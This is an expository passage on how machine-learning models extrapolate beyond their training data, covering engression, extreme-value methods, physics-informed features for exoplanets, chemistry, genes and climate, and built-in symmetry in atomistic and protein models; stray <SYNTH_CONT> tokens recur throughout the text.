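Some statistical methods are designed to extrapolate without specifying the mechanism. *Engression*, which Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen published in 2025, assumes that noise is added to the input, Y = g(X + ε), rather than to the output, as in the usual model, Y = g(X) + ε. It also assumes that g is either always increasing or always decreasing.

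Suppose g(u) = u², the training inputs run from 5 to 10, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the input before g is applied. At x = 10, the median output is g(10) = 100. About 16% of outputs exceed g(11) = 121, and about 2% exceed g(12) = 144. The spread of outputs at x = 10 therefore shows how g continues beyond 10. The model can learn the size of the noise from inputs within the training range. For example, about 16% of outputs at x = 8 exceed 81, the median output at x = 9. A network that predicts only the mean discards this information.

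The method can extrapolate only as far as the noise extends, so with a realistic sample it might extend the function by two or three standard deviations. If the noise is instead added after g is applied, the spread at x = 10 contains no information about g(11). The data can partly show whether the noise enters before g, because input noise makes the outputs vary more where the function is steeper. In this example, the gap between the median and the 16% level grows from 11 at x = 5 to 21 at x = 10.

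Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) extend the idea to new combinations of inputs in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*. They trained models on cancer drugs given one at a time and tested them on pairs. On one collection of screens, the mean squared error was 1.05 for their method, 1.48 for engression and 2.52 for an ordinary network. On a second collection, the ordinary network had a slightly lower error than both, and a model that added up each drug's separate effect did best, with an error of 0.73. In eight further tasks, the models were trained on only 39 examples, each varying one training setting, and had to predict how well combinations of settings would work. Engression had a lower error than the ordinary network in all eight.

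These results suggest that the assumptions often help, but don't show that they are true. Šola and colleagues prove that their model can recover the function for unseen combinations under a long list of conditions, but they acknowledge that the networks they train don't explicitly enforce all of these conditions.

Extreme-value methods address a different problem, the probability of outcomes larger than any on record. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain that for most well-known distributions the part above a high threshold u has approximately the same form:

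Pr(X > x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ),

where σ sets the scale and γ the heaviness of the tail. This *generalised Pareto distribution* plays a role for extremes like that of the normal distribution for averages. The modeller need not know the whole distribution, only that its tail is regular enough for the approximation to hold.

Even this mild assumption allows very different extrapolations. Suppose 5% of a river's daily flows exceed 100 units and σ is 20. The flow that the river exceeds on one day in 10,000 is then about 171 if γ = −0.2, 224 if γ = 0 and 347 if γ = 0.2. Flows cannot exceed 200 if γ = −0.2, but they have no upper limit if γ = 0.2. We have to estimate γ from the few days above the threshold, and raising the threshold improves the approximation but leaves fewer days to use.

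Engelke and colleagues say that flexible models such as neural networks make almost no assumptions about the data-generating process and so behave arbitrarily where data are missing. This is a fair description of how the predictions relate to the truth, but the predictions themselves follow regular patterns. A modeller who knows that a ReLU network will continue in a straight line can ask beforehand whether a straight line is plausible.

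## Features taken from scientific knowledge

Scientists may know a law that relates a quantity to others, or a ratio that stays roughly constant when conditions change. A modeller can build either kind of knowledge into the feature map.

### Kepler's third law and distant planets

Suppose a planet of mass m circles a star of mass M at distance a and takes a time T for each orbit. The star's gravity supplies the force that keeps the planet on its circle, so

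GMm/a² = m·a·(2π/T)²,

where G is the gravitational constant. The planet's mass cancels, which leaves T² = 4π²a³/(GM). This is Kepler's third law, and it also holds for elliptical orbits if a is half the ellipse's longest diameter. If we measure T in years, a in astronomical units (AU, the Earth's distance from the Sun) and M in solar masses, then 4π²/G equals 1, because T, a and M are all 1 for the Earth's orbit. Taking logarithms gives

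log T = 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M.

The law therefore supplies the features log a and log M, the label log T, and a linear model class. Aguilar and colleagues used this combination to predict the periods of exoplanets (planets outside the solar system) that orbit far from their stars. They trained on 1,881 planets closer than 0.5 AU to their stars and tested on 481 planets between 0.5 and 20 AU.

| Features | Model | Error on W | Error beyond W |
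|---|---|---|---|
| a, M | MLP | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| log a, log M | MLP | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| log a, log M | OLS | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| log a, M | OLS | 7.6% | 14.1% |
| log a | OLS | 16.4% | 21.2% |
| a, log M | OLS | 83.1% | over 9,999% |
| log a, log M, log of the star's radius and temperature | OLS | 4.3% | 4.4% |

OLS estimated the two weights as 1.493 and −0.493. An error of 0.007 in the first weight changes the predicted period by only 2.6% as the distance grows from 0.5 to 20 AU. With the same features, the MLP fitted the close-in planets about as well as OLS did, but its tanh units level off beyond them, as they did on x². A planet around a Sun-like star has a period of about 129 days at 0.5 AU and 11 years at 5 AU, so a prediction that levels off is soon far too low.

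In the OLS rows, leaving out the mass does far less harm than leaving the distance on its ordinary scale, because distances in the test set go up to 40 times the edge of the training window, while the masses of stars vary much less. The two irrelevant features in the last row do almost no harm, so the modeller did not have to know in advance that they were irrelevant.

However, many of the distances in the experiment were probably calculated with Kepler's third law, the law under test. Astronomers who detect a planet by the dimming or wobbling of its star measure the period directly, and they usually use the law to calculate the distance from the period and the star's mass. The NASA Exoplanet Archive's *About the Planetary Systems Composite Planet Data Table* advises caution with the data on any one planet, because a row may combine different sources and include calculated values. For planets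 found by direct imaging or microlensing, the archive gives the separation as it appears on the sky instead of the size of the orbit. The circularity in the calculated distances doesn't affect the comparison between models, which all had the same data, but it makes the 3.8% error weak evidence about planets.

### Reaction rates

In chemistry, the law of *mass action* states that two substances react at a rate proportional to the product of their concentrations. Doubling both concentrations quadruples the rate, because molecules of the two kinds meet four times as often. Aguilar and colleagues simulated a tank with two such substances. The concentration of the first, x₁, changes at the rate

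F − B·x₁ − R·x₁x₂,

where F = 0.5 is the inflow, B = 0.1 sets the outflow and R = 1 sets the speed of the reaction. The second substance follows the same equation with x₁ and x₂ exchanged.

The rate is a weighted sum of the features 1, x₁ and x₁x₂. The training data had both concentrations between 0.4 and 1.2, and the test covered the rest of the square from 0 to 2. OLS recovered the three constants and had an error of 0.0%. The error was 24.4% for an MLP on the raw concentrations and 16.9% for an MLP on the product features. The product reaches 4 in the test region but only 1.44 in the training data, so even a model given the product has to continue a straight line beyond the training range, which the MLP doesn't do.

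A modeller can choose useful features without knowing the full equation. When Aguilar and colleagues gave sparse regression the two raw concentrations and had it select from polynomial terms, it kept three terms and again extrapolated almost exactly. The modeller needed to know only that both concentrations matter and that a few simple products might be enough. With only x₁, the regression couldn't form the product of the two concentrations, and its normalised squared error beyond the window was 0.42.

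### Finding genes in other organisms

The third test uses facts about genes instead of an equation. Cells read the protein-coding parts of DNA in groups of three letters, called *codons*. Of the 64 possible codons, 61 stand for amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and three (TAA, TAG and TGA) mark the end of a protein. Almost all organisms use the same code.

Aguilar and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to decide whether a stretch of 300 letters came from a coding region. The training data were 5,000 coding and 5,000 non-coding stretches from baker's yeast. They then tested the network on another yeast chromosome and, without further training, on five other organisms.

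The feature map adds three kinds of features. The first measures how strongly the sequence repeats with a period of three letters. The second counts stop codons. If DNA letters were equally common and in random order, 100 successive triplets would have less than a 1% chance of containing no stop codon, but the inside of a gene contains none when read from the right letter. Since the right starting letter is unknown, the feature map counts stop codons from each of the three possible starting letters and sorts the counts. The third gives the frequencies of the amino acids that the triplets would produce.

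The table gives AUC scores. GC content is the share of the letters G and C in an organism's DNA. The standard network has only learned position features.

| Organism | GC content | Standard network | With codon period | With all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S. cerevisiae* (baker's yeast) | 38% | 0.745 | 0.903 | 0.962 |
| *P. falciparum* (malaria parasite) | 19% | 0.606 | 0.905 | 0.960 |
| *S. pombe* (fission yeast) | 36% | 0.823 | 0.917 | 0.953 |
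| *B. subtilis* (soil bacterium) | 44% | 0.667 | 0.891 | 0.926 |
| *E. coli* (gut bacterium) | 50% | 0.599 | 0.783 | 0.839 |
| *M. tuberculosis* | 65% | 0.459 | 0.718 | 0.750 |

The features improved the score for every organism. On *M. tuberculosis*, the standard network did worse than chance, and even the version with all the features scored only 0.750. Aguilar and colleagues attribute this to the organism's unusually high GC content. Across the five new organisms, the scores in the last column fall steadily as GC content rises. One likely reason is that stop codons consist mostly of A and T. In randomly ordered DNA, 100 triplets contain about ten stop codons at a GC content of 19%, but only two or three at 65%, so the absence of stop codons is much weaker evidence of a gene when GC content is high. This can't be the whole explanation, because the version without stop counts also did worst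 on *M. tuberculosis*.

The three features raised the score by an average of 0.25 on the other organisms, but they also raised it by 0.22 on yeast itself, so much of the improvement has little to do with extrapolation. The standard network had not learned to find yeast genes well, perhaps because it had too few examples. In the exoplanet test, by contrast, the MLP and OLS used the same features and did equally well on close-in planets, differing only beyond the window.

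### Humidity and buoyancy in a warmer climate

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells that are often about 100 km wide. Storm clouds are much smaller, so the model needs a rule that estimates their combined effect on each cell. A neural network can learn this rule from simulations detailed enough to resolve storms. But a network trained on today's climate has to work in a warmer one, where such networks often fail.

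Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, looked for features whose distributions stay nearly the same as the climate warms. They simulated an ocean-covered planet in a reference climate and in climates 4 °C colder and 4 °C warmer at the surface. A neural network received the temperature and humidity at 30 heights in a column of air, plus surface pressure, sunlight and the heat flowing from the surface. It predicted how fast small-scale processes heat and moisten the air at each height, including the separate effects of sunlight and infrared radiation. In the main test, they trained the network on the cold climate and tested it on the warm one.

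Humidity caused the most trouble. The raw input is *specific humidity*, q, the mass of water vapour per kilogram of air. Its upper limit, the saturation value q_sat, rises almost exponentially with temperature, from about 14.6 grams at 20 °C to 23.5 grams at 28 °C at sea level. Humid air in the warm climate therefore often contains more vapour than any air in the training data.

Beucler and colleagues replaced specific humidity, q, with *relative humidity*, which is approximately q/q_sat. A kilogram of air with 12 grams of vapour has a relative humidity of 82% at 20 °C but only 51% at 28 °C. Relative humidity matters for clouds because vapour condenses at about 100%. They measured the shift between the cold and warm climates by the Hellinger distance, which is 0% for identical distributions and 100% for distributions that don't overlap. At a height of roughly 4 km, the distance was 35% for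 specific humidity and 8% for relative humidity. The *saturation deficit*, q_sat − q, also describes how far the air is from saturation, but its distance was 37% because the deficit grows with q_sat. A feature with a clear physical meaning can therefore shift as much as the raw input.

For temperature they used *plume buoyancy*, which describes how strongly air from near the surface would tend to keep rising if it reached a given height. Rising air that doesn't mix with its surroundings roughly conserves its *moist static energy*,

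h = c·T + L·q + g·z,

where c is the heat capacity of air, L the heat that vapour releases when it condenses, g the acceleration due to gravity and z the height. Let h_par be the energy of the air near the surface. If this air is saturated when it arrives at a height where the surrounding temperature is T, its own temperature T_par satisfies

h_par = c·T_par + L·q_sat(T_par) + g·z.

Write h_sat for the energy that the surrounding air would have if it were saturated, c·T + L·q_sat(T) + g·z. Subtracting it, and treating q_sat as a straight line over the small gap between T and T_par, gives

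h_par − h_sat ≈ κ·c·(T_par − T), with κ = 1 + (L/c)·dq_sat/dT.

Buoyancy, the upward acceleration g(T_par − T)/T, therefore equals g(h_par − h_sat)/(κcT). A warmer climate raises both h_par and h_sat, and much of the increase cancels in their difference. At about 1.5 km, the Hellinger distance was 64% for temperature and 15% for buoyancy.

A simpler candidate, the difference between temperatures near the surface and at each height, did even better at 1.5 km, with a distance of 6%. But it did badly near the top of the weather layer, where temperatures change little as the surface warms. At about 14 km its distance was 54%, compared with 34% for raw temperature. Buoyancy, at 42%, was also worse than raw temperature there in this simulation, but it was better in the two other atmosphere models that Beucler and colleagues used.

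The third transformation concerns the heat that evaporation carries away from the surface. Beucler and colleagues divided it by the saturation deficit of the near-surface air, which leaves a quantity roughly proportional to wind speed. The transformation works less well over land, where evaporation also depends on plants and soil.

The mean squared errors, in W²/m⁴, were:

| Model | Trained on | Error in the cold climate | Error in the warm climate |
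|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, raw inputs | cold | 288 | 759 |
| Linear regression, new features | cold | 295 | 671 |
| Neural network, raw inputs | cold | 172 | 2,167 |
| Neural network, new features | cold | 169 | 422 |
| Neural network, raw inputs | warm | 386 | 362 |

The new features cut the network's error in the warm climate by about four fifths, to within 17% of the error of a network trained on the warm climate. They made almost no difference in the cold climate, so ordinary validation would not have shown their advantage. With raw inputs, the network's error in the warm climate grew as it trained longer on the cold climate.

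The features helped linear regression much less. It already extrapolated better than the network when both used raw inputs, but it is too simple to fit either climate well.

Beucler and colleagues also tried transforming the outputs, which amounts to choosing a label map. Even correcting the predictions with the true distribution of each output in the warm climate raised R² for heating in the middle of the atmosphere only from 0.58 to 0.62.

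Features that work under warming don't necessarily work under other changes. When Beucler and colleagues trained on the cold ocean planet and tested on an equally cold planet with continents, the new features reduced the error from 1,098 with raw inputs to 297. But dropout and batch normalisation, two standard techniques for preventing overfitting, reduced it to 258 without any physics-based features, and linear regression on raw inputs had an error of 242. Combining the new features with the standard techniques gave the lowest error, 224.

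### Why the order of the transformations matters

When Beucler and colleagues first tested the temperature transformation alone, it seemed to make extrapolation worse, but it helped after they replaced specific humidity with relative humidity. They therefore recommend starting with the input that causes the largest errors and keeping each successful change while testing the next. For their network, the order was humidity, temperature and then surface heat. Relative humidity alone cut the error in the warm tropics by a factor of 5 to 10.

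The paper explains that humidity shifts so much that it dominates the results. Another possible reason is that a network given raw humidity needs the temperature to calculate how close the air is to saturation. Replacing temperature with buoyancy makes this calculation harder and leaves the humidity values as unfamiliar as before. When the input is relative humidity, the feature map has already done the calculation.

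A modeller who tested each transformation separately and discarded those that failed would have lost a useful one. The same mistake could be made in Aguilar and colleagues' periodic benchmark, where wrapping only some of the inputs did harm.

### Learning the features from unlabelled data

Finding these transformations took expert knowledge and much trial and error. *CERA* (Liu and O'Gorman, 2025) tries to learn them instead. The method needs inputs from both the present and the warmer climate, but outputs only from the present one. The warmer-climate inputs could come from an ordinary climate model, while the outputs require a computationally intensive simulation that resolves storms.

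At each height, an encoder network turns temperature and water content into three numbers. A decoder reconstructs the original inputs from all three, and a predictor estimates the effects of small-scale processes from only two of them. Training minimises a weighted sum of the reconstruction error, the prediction error in the present climate, and how much the distributions of the predictor's two inputs differ between the two climates. The third number can hold information that is needed for reconstruction but differs between the climates, so the predictor should not use it.

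The *earth mover's distance* measures how much values from the two climates differ. For single numbers, it is the average gap between values of the same rank in two equally large samples, one from each climate. For example, the samples 1, 2, 4 and 2, 3, 6 have gaps of 1, 1 and 2, so the distance is 4/3.

An encoder that always returned the same number would make this distance zero, but its output would be useless. Liu and O'Gorman therefore gave the distance the largest weight that didn't make the encoder's outputs collapse towards a constant.

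They compared CERA with a network on raw inputs and a network on relative humidity and buoyancy. The average R² over five outputs was:

| Features | Present climate | 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

In a repeat of the comparison with outputs closer to those of Beucler and colleagues, CERA and the hand-made features did about equally well in the warmer climate. The hand-made features also gave more consistent results across random seeds. In the warmer climate, the network with hand-made features predicted too little rain at almost all intensities. CERA matched the frequency of the most extreme rain, above 300 mm a day, but underestimated the frequency of rain between 40 and 300 mm. It also lost accuracy in the lowest layer of the tropical atmosphere.

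CERA avoids part of the extrapolation problem because its encoder is also trained on inputs from the warmer climate. But it still relies on the relation between the encoder's numbers and the outputs being the same in both climates, which matching distributions doesn't guarantee. A learned quantity could have the same distribution in both climates while the same value leads to different amounts of rain, and training without outputs from the warmer climate wouldn't reveal the error.

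Liu and O'Gorman have not yet run CERA inside a climate model, where its errors would feed back into its own inputs. Climate emulation, the use of fast learned models to project the climate, also remains an open problem. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an out-of-distribution task of the kind on which modern machine learning is most likely to fail.

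### The objection from hindsight

In several of these experiments, the people who chose the features already knew the answer. Aguilar and colleagues generated the chemical data from the same three terms they supplied as features. Without noise, the success of OLS follows from algebra. Their exoplanet features come from a law that astronomers have known for four centuries and probably used to fill in part of the table. Neither experiment is evidence that someone who didn't know the law could have found the right features.

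The experiments are still useful despite this objection. An engineer who has a reliable law has good reason to use it, and it was not obvious beforehand that an MLP would still have a 60.9% error on the right features. But the experiments don't show how often such knowledge is available. Researchers who train transformers on planetary orbits study the harder question of whether a network can find the law by itself.

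The objection applies only partly to the gene detector. Its designers knew that almost all organisms share the genetic code, but that doesn't determine which stretches of a new genome are genes, and the detector could have performed poorly, as it nearly did on *M. tuberculosis*. The knowledge also came from outside the training data, which seems necessary, given Proposition 1, when those data can't separate the candidates. Stain normalisation for tissue images likewise uses outside knowledge, in this case the physics of how dyes absorb light.

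The climate experiments avoid this problem more clearly, because no one has a formula for the combined effect of storms on a large cell of air. As a precaution, Beucler and colleagues also gave their transformations no adjustable parameters and ranked them only by how well a network trained on the cold climate did in the reference climate of one atmosphere model. They then tested on the warmest climate and two other atmosphere models, none of which they had used for the ranking.

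CERA relies least on knowing the features in advance. However, Liu and O'Gorman ran some initial tests in the warmer climate before they settled the final weights, so they had not fully held out that climate's outputs.

All these climate results also depend on the same simulation program, SAM. Two of the three atmosphere models in Beucler and colleagues' study use small copies of SAM to calculate storms. The third is SAM itself, which also produced the data for CERA. Features that work for SAM's simulated clouds may work less well for real ones, and there are no observations of an Earth 4 °C warmer to test this. Liu and O'Gorman suggest a more modest use, training a model on recent decades to predict the next few, and observations could eventually test those predictions.

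## Structure built into the network

The climate features changed a network's inputs. A modeller can instead leave the inputs alone and restrict what the network can compute from them. For example, a network can predict a molecule's energy by applying one fitted function to each atom's surroundings and adding up the results. Renumbering the atoms cannot change the sum, so the assumption that numbering is irrelevant is built into the model class rather than the feature map.

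### Invariance and equivariance

If we turn a molecule by 90 degrees, its energy stays the same, but the forces on its atoms turn with it, so a force of (3, 0) becomes (0, 3). The energy is *invariant* under rotation and the forces are *equivariant*. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, write the general condition as

f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x) for every transformation g in the group,

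where g acts on the input and ρ(g) is the matching change in the output. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) changes nothing.

A simple equivariant network could compute the force on atom i as

Fᵢ = Σⱼ a(|xⱼ − xᵢ|)·(xⱼ − xᵢ),

where a is an MLP that receives only the distance between two atoms. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, and so every value of a. It turns every displacement xⱼ − xᵢ, so the sum turns too. This is true for any weights, even before training. It can also be a false assumption. In an electric field with a fixed direction, the true forces depend on how the molecule is oriented, and no amount of data could teach this network that.

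### Exact in some directions only

Rocha and colleagues describe a symmetric network as working on a *quotient space*, where all inputs related by the symmetry count as one point. For rotations of the plane about the origin, each circle around the origin becomes a single point, so inputs differ only in their distance r from the origin. Training data at one angle therefore apply to every angle. Wrapping a periodic input onto a circle has the same effect, where the symmetry is a shift by a whole number of periods.

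Building rotational symmetry into a network by removing the angle from its input doesn't necessarily help it extrapolate to new distances. Rocha and colleagues showed this with the target 1/r², using a group of networks that received only the distance r. The networks' error was 0.049 on ordinary test points and 0.046 at angles missing from the training data. At distances missing from the training data, it was 4.88, about twice the 2.42 of generic networks without the symmetry. This result covers only one target, so it doesn't show that symmetry usually makes extrapolation in distance worse.

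### Algorithmic alignment

A network can also have a step of a calculation built into it. A *graph neural network* works on nodes joined by edges, such as towns joined by roads. In each round, an MLP shared by all nodes computes a message from each neighbour of a node, and the node combines these messages into a new value, usually by adding them.

One standard way to find shortest paths, the Bellman–Ford algorithm, has almost the same form. If d_k(u) is the shortest distance from the start to node u in at most k steps, then

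d_k(u) = min over neighbours v of [d_{k−1}(v) + w(v, u)],

where w(v, u) is the length of the edge from v to u. Suppose u has two neighbours, at distances 4 and 7 from the start, with edges of length 5 and 1 leading to u. The two routes have lengths 9 and 8, so the answer is 8. If the network combines messages by taking their minimum, its MLP only has to learn to add two numbers. If it adds the messages, its MLPs have to imitate the minimum, which is not linear.

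The difference matters because ReLU networks continue in straight lines outside their data. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed that a network extrapolates well if its architecture or its inputs supply the nonlinear steps and leave only nearly linear ones to the MLPs. They call this *linear algorithmic alignment*, and they tested it on three tasks:

| Task | Training data | Test data | What helped |
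|---|---|---|---|
| Largest number of edges at any node | 20–30 nodes | 50–100 nodes | maximum instead of sum |
| Shortest path | 20–40 nodes, edge lengths 1–5 | 50–70 nodes, edge lengths up to 10 | minimum instead of sum |
| Motion of three bodies under gravity | at least 30 m apart | 1–20 m apart, or with doubled masses | transformed inputs |

In all three, the change affected the percentage error much less inside the training range than outside it. The networks extrapolated badly on both graph tasks when they used sums.

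For gravity, Xu and colleagues did not change the architecture but gave each pair of bodies an extra input, m·(x′ − x)/|x′ − x|³, where x is the position of the body whose motion the network predicts, and x′ and m are the position and mass of the other. The positions and masses already determine this quantity, so it adds no information. But it leaves the network only a linear function to learn, because a body's next velocity is its current velocity plus a constant times the sum of these inputs. The same body pulls 900 times as hard from 1 m as from 30 m, which puts the new input far outside its training range, but the relationship is still linear there. The input is Newton's law of gravitation apart from a constant, so the objection from hindsight applies here too.

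The right architecture still needs suitable training data. Xu and colleagues proved that an idealised network with a built-in maximum operation learns to find the largest number of edges at any node if the training graphs vary enough. Graphs that are all rings do not meet this condition, because every node has exactly two edges. For shortest paths, errors were high when the training graphs had very few or very many edges.

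### Building in a law of motion

A *Hamiltonian neural network*, which Sam Greydanus and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds in the form of the equations of mechanics. The network learns a single function H(q, p), the energy of a system with position q and momentum p. The motion then follows from

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

By the chain rule, H changes along the motion at the rate

(∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0,

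so the network conserves its energy whatever function it has learned. Rocha and colleagues call the conservation exact, which is right for these equations, though a computer that follows them in finite steps adds a small error.

However, the network conserves the energy it has learned, which may be wrong. For example, a weight on a spring with true energy (p² + q²)/2, released at q = 1, moves as cos t. If the network has learned (p² + 1.21q²)/2, it predicts cos 1.1t instead. After five true oscillations, the real weight is back at 1 and the predicted one is at −1. The learned energy stays constant throughout the predicted motion, but the true energy varies between 0.5 and 0.605. The form of the equations also rules out friction, so a basic network of this kind is wrong for a swing that slowly comes to rest.

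*Physics-informed neural networks*, which Maziar Raissi and colleagues described in 2019, put the law into the training loss instead. Suppose we know that a quantity grows at a rate equal to its size, y′ = y, and have measurements from t = 0 to 1. We can train an ordinary network f to minimise

(error on the measurements) + λ·(average of (f′(t) − f(t))² at chosen times),

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The chosen times need no measurements, so they can run from 0 to 5. The equation then selects one continuation between 1 and 5, which the measurements alone could not do.

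Unlike the Hamiltonian form, the penalty does not change the model class. After t = 5, the activation function determines how the network continues. Before that, the network satisfies the law only approximately. If f starts at the right value and |f′ − f| never exceeds ε, the error at time t can still reach ε(eᵗ − 1), which is about 147ε at t = 5.

### Which outputs inherit a network's limits

Nearly every modern architecture contains an MLP, but the examples above don't all fail in the same places. Rocha and colleagues explain this by the *inference path*, the chain of calculations from the input to a given output. An output is limited by every fitted part on its path, and by no others. In the network that receives only r, the fitted part computes the prediction from r, after the angle has been discarded. In a Hamiltonian network, the fitted energy function determines the trajectory, but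 conservation follows from the equations around it, which are not fitted.

The rule is useful because one can apply it to a design before training. It applies better to properties of an output than to the output itself. In a Hamiltonian network, for example, the value of the energy depends on the fitted part, and only its constancy is guaranteed. Inheriting a limit from the fitted part may also be harmless. The shortest-path network has MLPs between its input and output, but they extrapolate in straight lines, which is correct for addition.

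Rocha and colleagues conclude more broadly that a network is exact only where a person has built in the right structure, and that making it larger improves only the fitted part. Many developers of large models expect instead that a general-purpose network will learn the structure by itself if it has enough data.

### Atomistic models with and without rotation symmetry

The dispute is most active over *interatomic potentials*, networks that replace slow quantum-mechanical calculations by predicting the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Many have rotation symmetry built in, while *unconstrained* ones learn it from examples, usually including randomly rotated copies.

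The best evidence for building structure into the network comes from *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025). They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples and measured how quickly the error falls as computing power and data increase. A larger scaling exponent means the error falls faster.

| Network | Treatment of rotation | Exponent for computing | Exponent for data |
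|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | none | 0.142 | 0.31 |
| EGNN | equivariant vectors | 0.173 | 0.39 |
| GemNet-OC | invariant distances and angles | 0.255 | 0.50 |
| eSEN | higher-order equivariant features | 0.403 | 0.75 |

Ten times the computing power cuts the error by 28% for the plain network and by 60% for eSEN, so the gap widens with scale. In a test with 1% of the data and many passes through it, training on rotated copies kept the plain network from overfitting but left its exponent at about 0.14. The four networks differ in more than symmetry, but the exponent for computing also rose within eSEN when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh gave it more detailed directional features.

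They left out transformers, which were unstable in their tests, but the main evidence on the other side comes from a transformer. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, scaled up the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), which has no built-in rotation symmetry. On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable materials, a version with 730 million parameters had an F1 score of 0.924, against 0.925 for eSEN, and it predicted heat-related vibrations better than the leading open models. On SPICE, a collection of molecules, a smaller version had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven test groups and lower force errors in five. This smaller version made three times as many passes through the data as eSEN, though Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total computation was similar.

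These results are hard to reconcile with a general law that unconstrained networks fall further behind as they grow. The plain network's low exponent may be due as much to its particular design as to the missing symmetry.

Enforcing exact symmetry can also take a lot of computation. Equivariant networks describe how a quantity varies with direction using a series of increasingly fine patterns. The computation needed to combine these patterns rises steeply with their fineness, or *angular order*, so designers cut the series short. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, fitted an equivariant network called MACE to electronic properties of one 64-atom gold structure and tested it on 99 others. For parts of the target above the cut-off, which the network could reach only by multiplying coarser patterns, it often fitted the training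 structure but did no better than predicting zero on new ones. With a high enough cut-off, it fitted the training structure and generalised to the others. The symmetry was correct in both cases, but cutting the series too short added a false assumption that a good training fit could hide.

Abbott and colleagues also trained PET on molecular dipoles, magnetic shielding and electron densities, whose symmetries are more complicated than those of energy. PET matched or outperformed existing reference models, usually equivariant ones, and ran faster.

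### Protein structure prediction

AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that transformed protein folding research in 2020, was equivariant. It also had attention layers designed around the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points cannot exceed the length of a detour through a third. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, uses it as an example of how an architecture can describe a scientific subject indirectly. Nobody can read the network's weights as statements about proteins, but its constraints fit what biologists know, which gives some reason to expect that it has learned real structure.

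AlphaFold 3 dropped strict equivariance in 2024. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) lists several later generators of molecules and materials that also dropped it, because training on rotated copies of the data gave similar performance with simpler code and less computation. *SimpleFold* (2025) went further, using only standard transformer blocks with three billion parameters, and was competitive with the best systems on the usual benchmarks.

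SimpleFold is weaker evidence against built-in structure than it appears. Its training data included about nine million *distilled* protein structures, which are predictions by earlier folding models, so it may have learned some of what was built into those models. Its benchmark scores also don't settle Kieval's point about how far to trust a model where nobody has checked it. That would require comparing models with and without built-in structure on proteins unlike any in their training data.

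### Accuracy on test data and accuracy beyond it

The scaling exponents and the SPICE scores come from held-out parts of the datasets used for training. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) explains why such tests can mislead. In every benchmark dataset it examined, some orientations were much more common than others. A network without built-in symmetry can therefore do well on test examples in the usual orientations and fail when someone rotates them.

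Researchers can test a network's symmetry directly by rotating the input and measuring how far the output departs from the equivariance condition. On test structures for a PET model, Domina and colleagues found that this departure was typically 10% of the total error for energies, 31% for forces and 26% for stress, so imperfect symmetry was a minor source of error on structures similar to the training data.

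*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) compared 64 potentials on small clusters and crystals that were not tailored to any model. It scored each departure d from exact symmetry as exp(−d/λ), with λ = 0.001 and a perfect score of 1. Models with built-in rotation symmetry mostly scored 1.000, while PET and two other unconstrained families scored 0.000. The scale is very strict, and a departure of 0.01 scores about 0.00005. A score of zero may therefore mean an error too small to matter in many applications, and Hänseroth and Dreßler don't recommend excluding any type of architecture. But they also found that as one potential was fine-tuned, its errors on reference data fell while its other properties deteriorated, until simulations with it failed.

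A user can restore most of the symmetry after training by rotating the input in many ways, turning each prediction back and averaging the results. Bigi and colleagues did this for their Matbench results, and it noticeably changed only one of the measures. In a simpler setting, *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports that a small network trained on transformed copies failed at a task that an invariant network solved, but that averaging its predictions over all the transformations made the two identical. Much of the dispute is therefore about when to impose the symmetry and what the drawbacks are.

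### What data can and cannot replace

Even PET has some symmetries built in. Bigi and colleagues explain which ones by estimating how many altered copies of a structure a network would need to see, if the energy changes noticeably when atoms move by about 0.1 ångström (a hundred-millionth of a millimetre):

| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Mirror inversion | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
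| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |
| Shifting a molecule in open space | infinitely many |

Rotating a molecule far enough returns it to its starting orientation, so a large dataset can cover the possible rotations, and a new orientation then lies among the training data. But a molecule can be shifted any distance, so a network trained on molecules within 10 metres of some origin has to extrapolate to one 20 metres away, unless its architecture ignores absolute position. PET and nearly all competing models ignore both position and the order of the atoms.

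Energy conservation is also hard to learn from examples. Some potentials predict forces directly, which is two to three times as fast as calculating them from the slope of a learned energy. But these forces need not correspond to any energy, and a simulation that uses them may steadily heat up. Hänseroth and Dreßler tested whether forces match the energy along a stretched bond in two versions of one potential, ORB-v3. The version that predicts forces directly scored 0.21, and the version that calculates them from the energy scored 0.82. Bigi and colleagues favour unconstrained models, but they found that direct-force models often do worse in applications than energy-based ones with equal or higher test errors. They recommend direct forces mainly for the first stage of training, or in combination with energy-based forces.

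The size of the system is a third case. Two identical cells of a crystal must have exactly twice the energy of one, and a network that adds up contributions from each atom's neighbourhood satisfies this automatically. The AllScAIP models instead let every atom attend to every other atom in the cell. Hänseroth and Dreßler tested whether predictions stay consistent when the same crystal is described differently, including by a larger cell. The two AllScAIP models scored 0.149 and 0.001, while the MACE models, which use only local neighbourhoods, scored 1.000. Training on larger cells might improve the AllScAIP scores, but the training data can't cover every size of crystal.

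## Positions and numbers in sequence models

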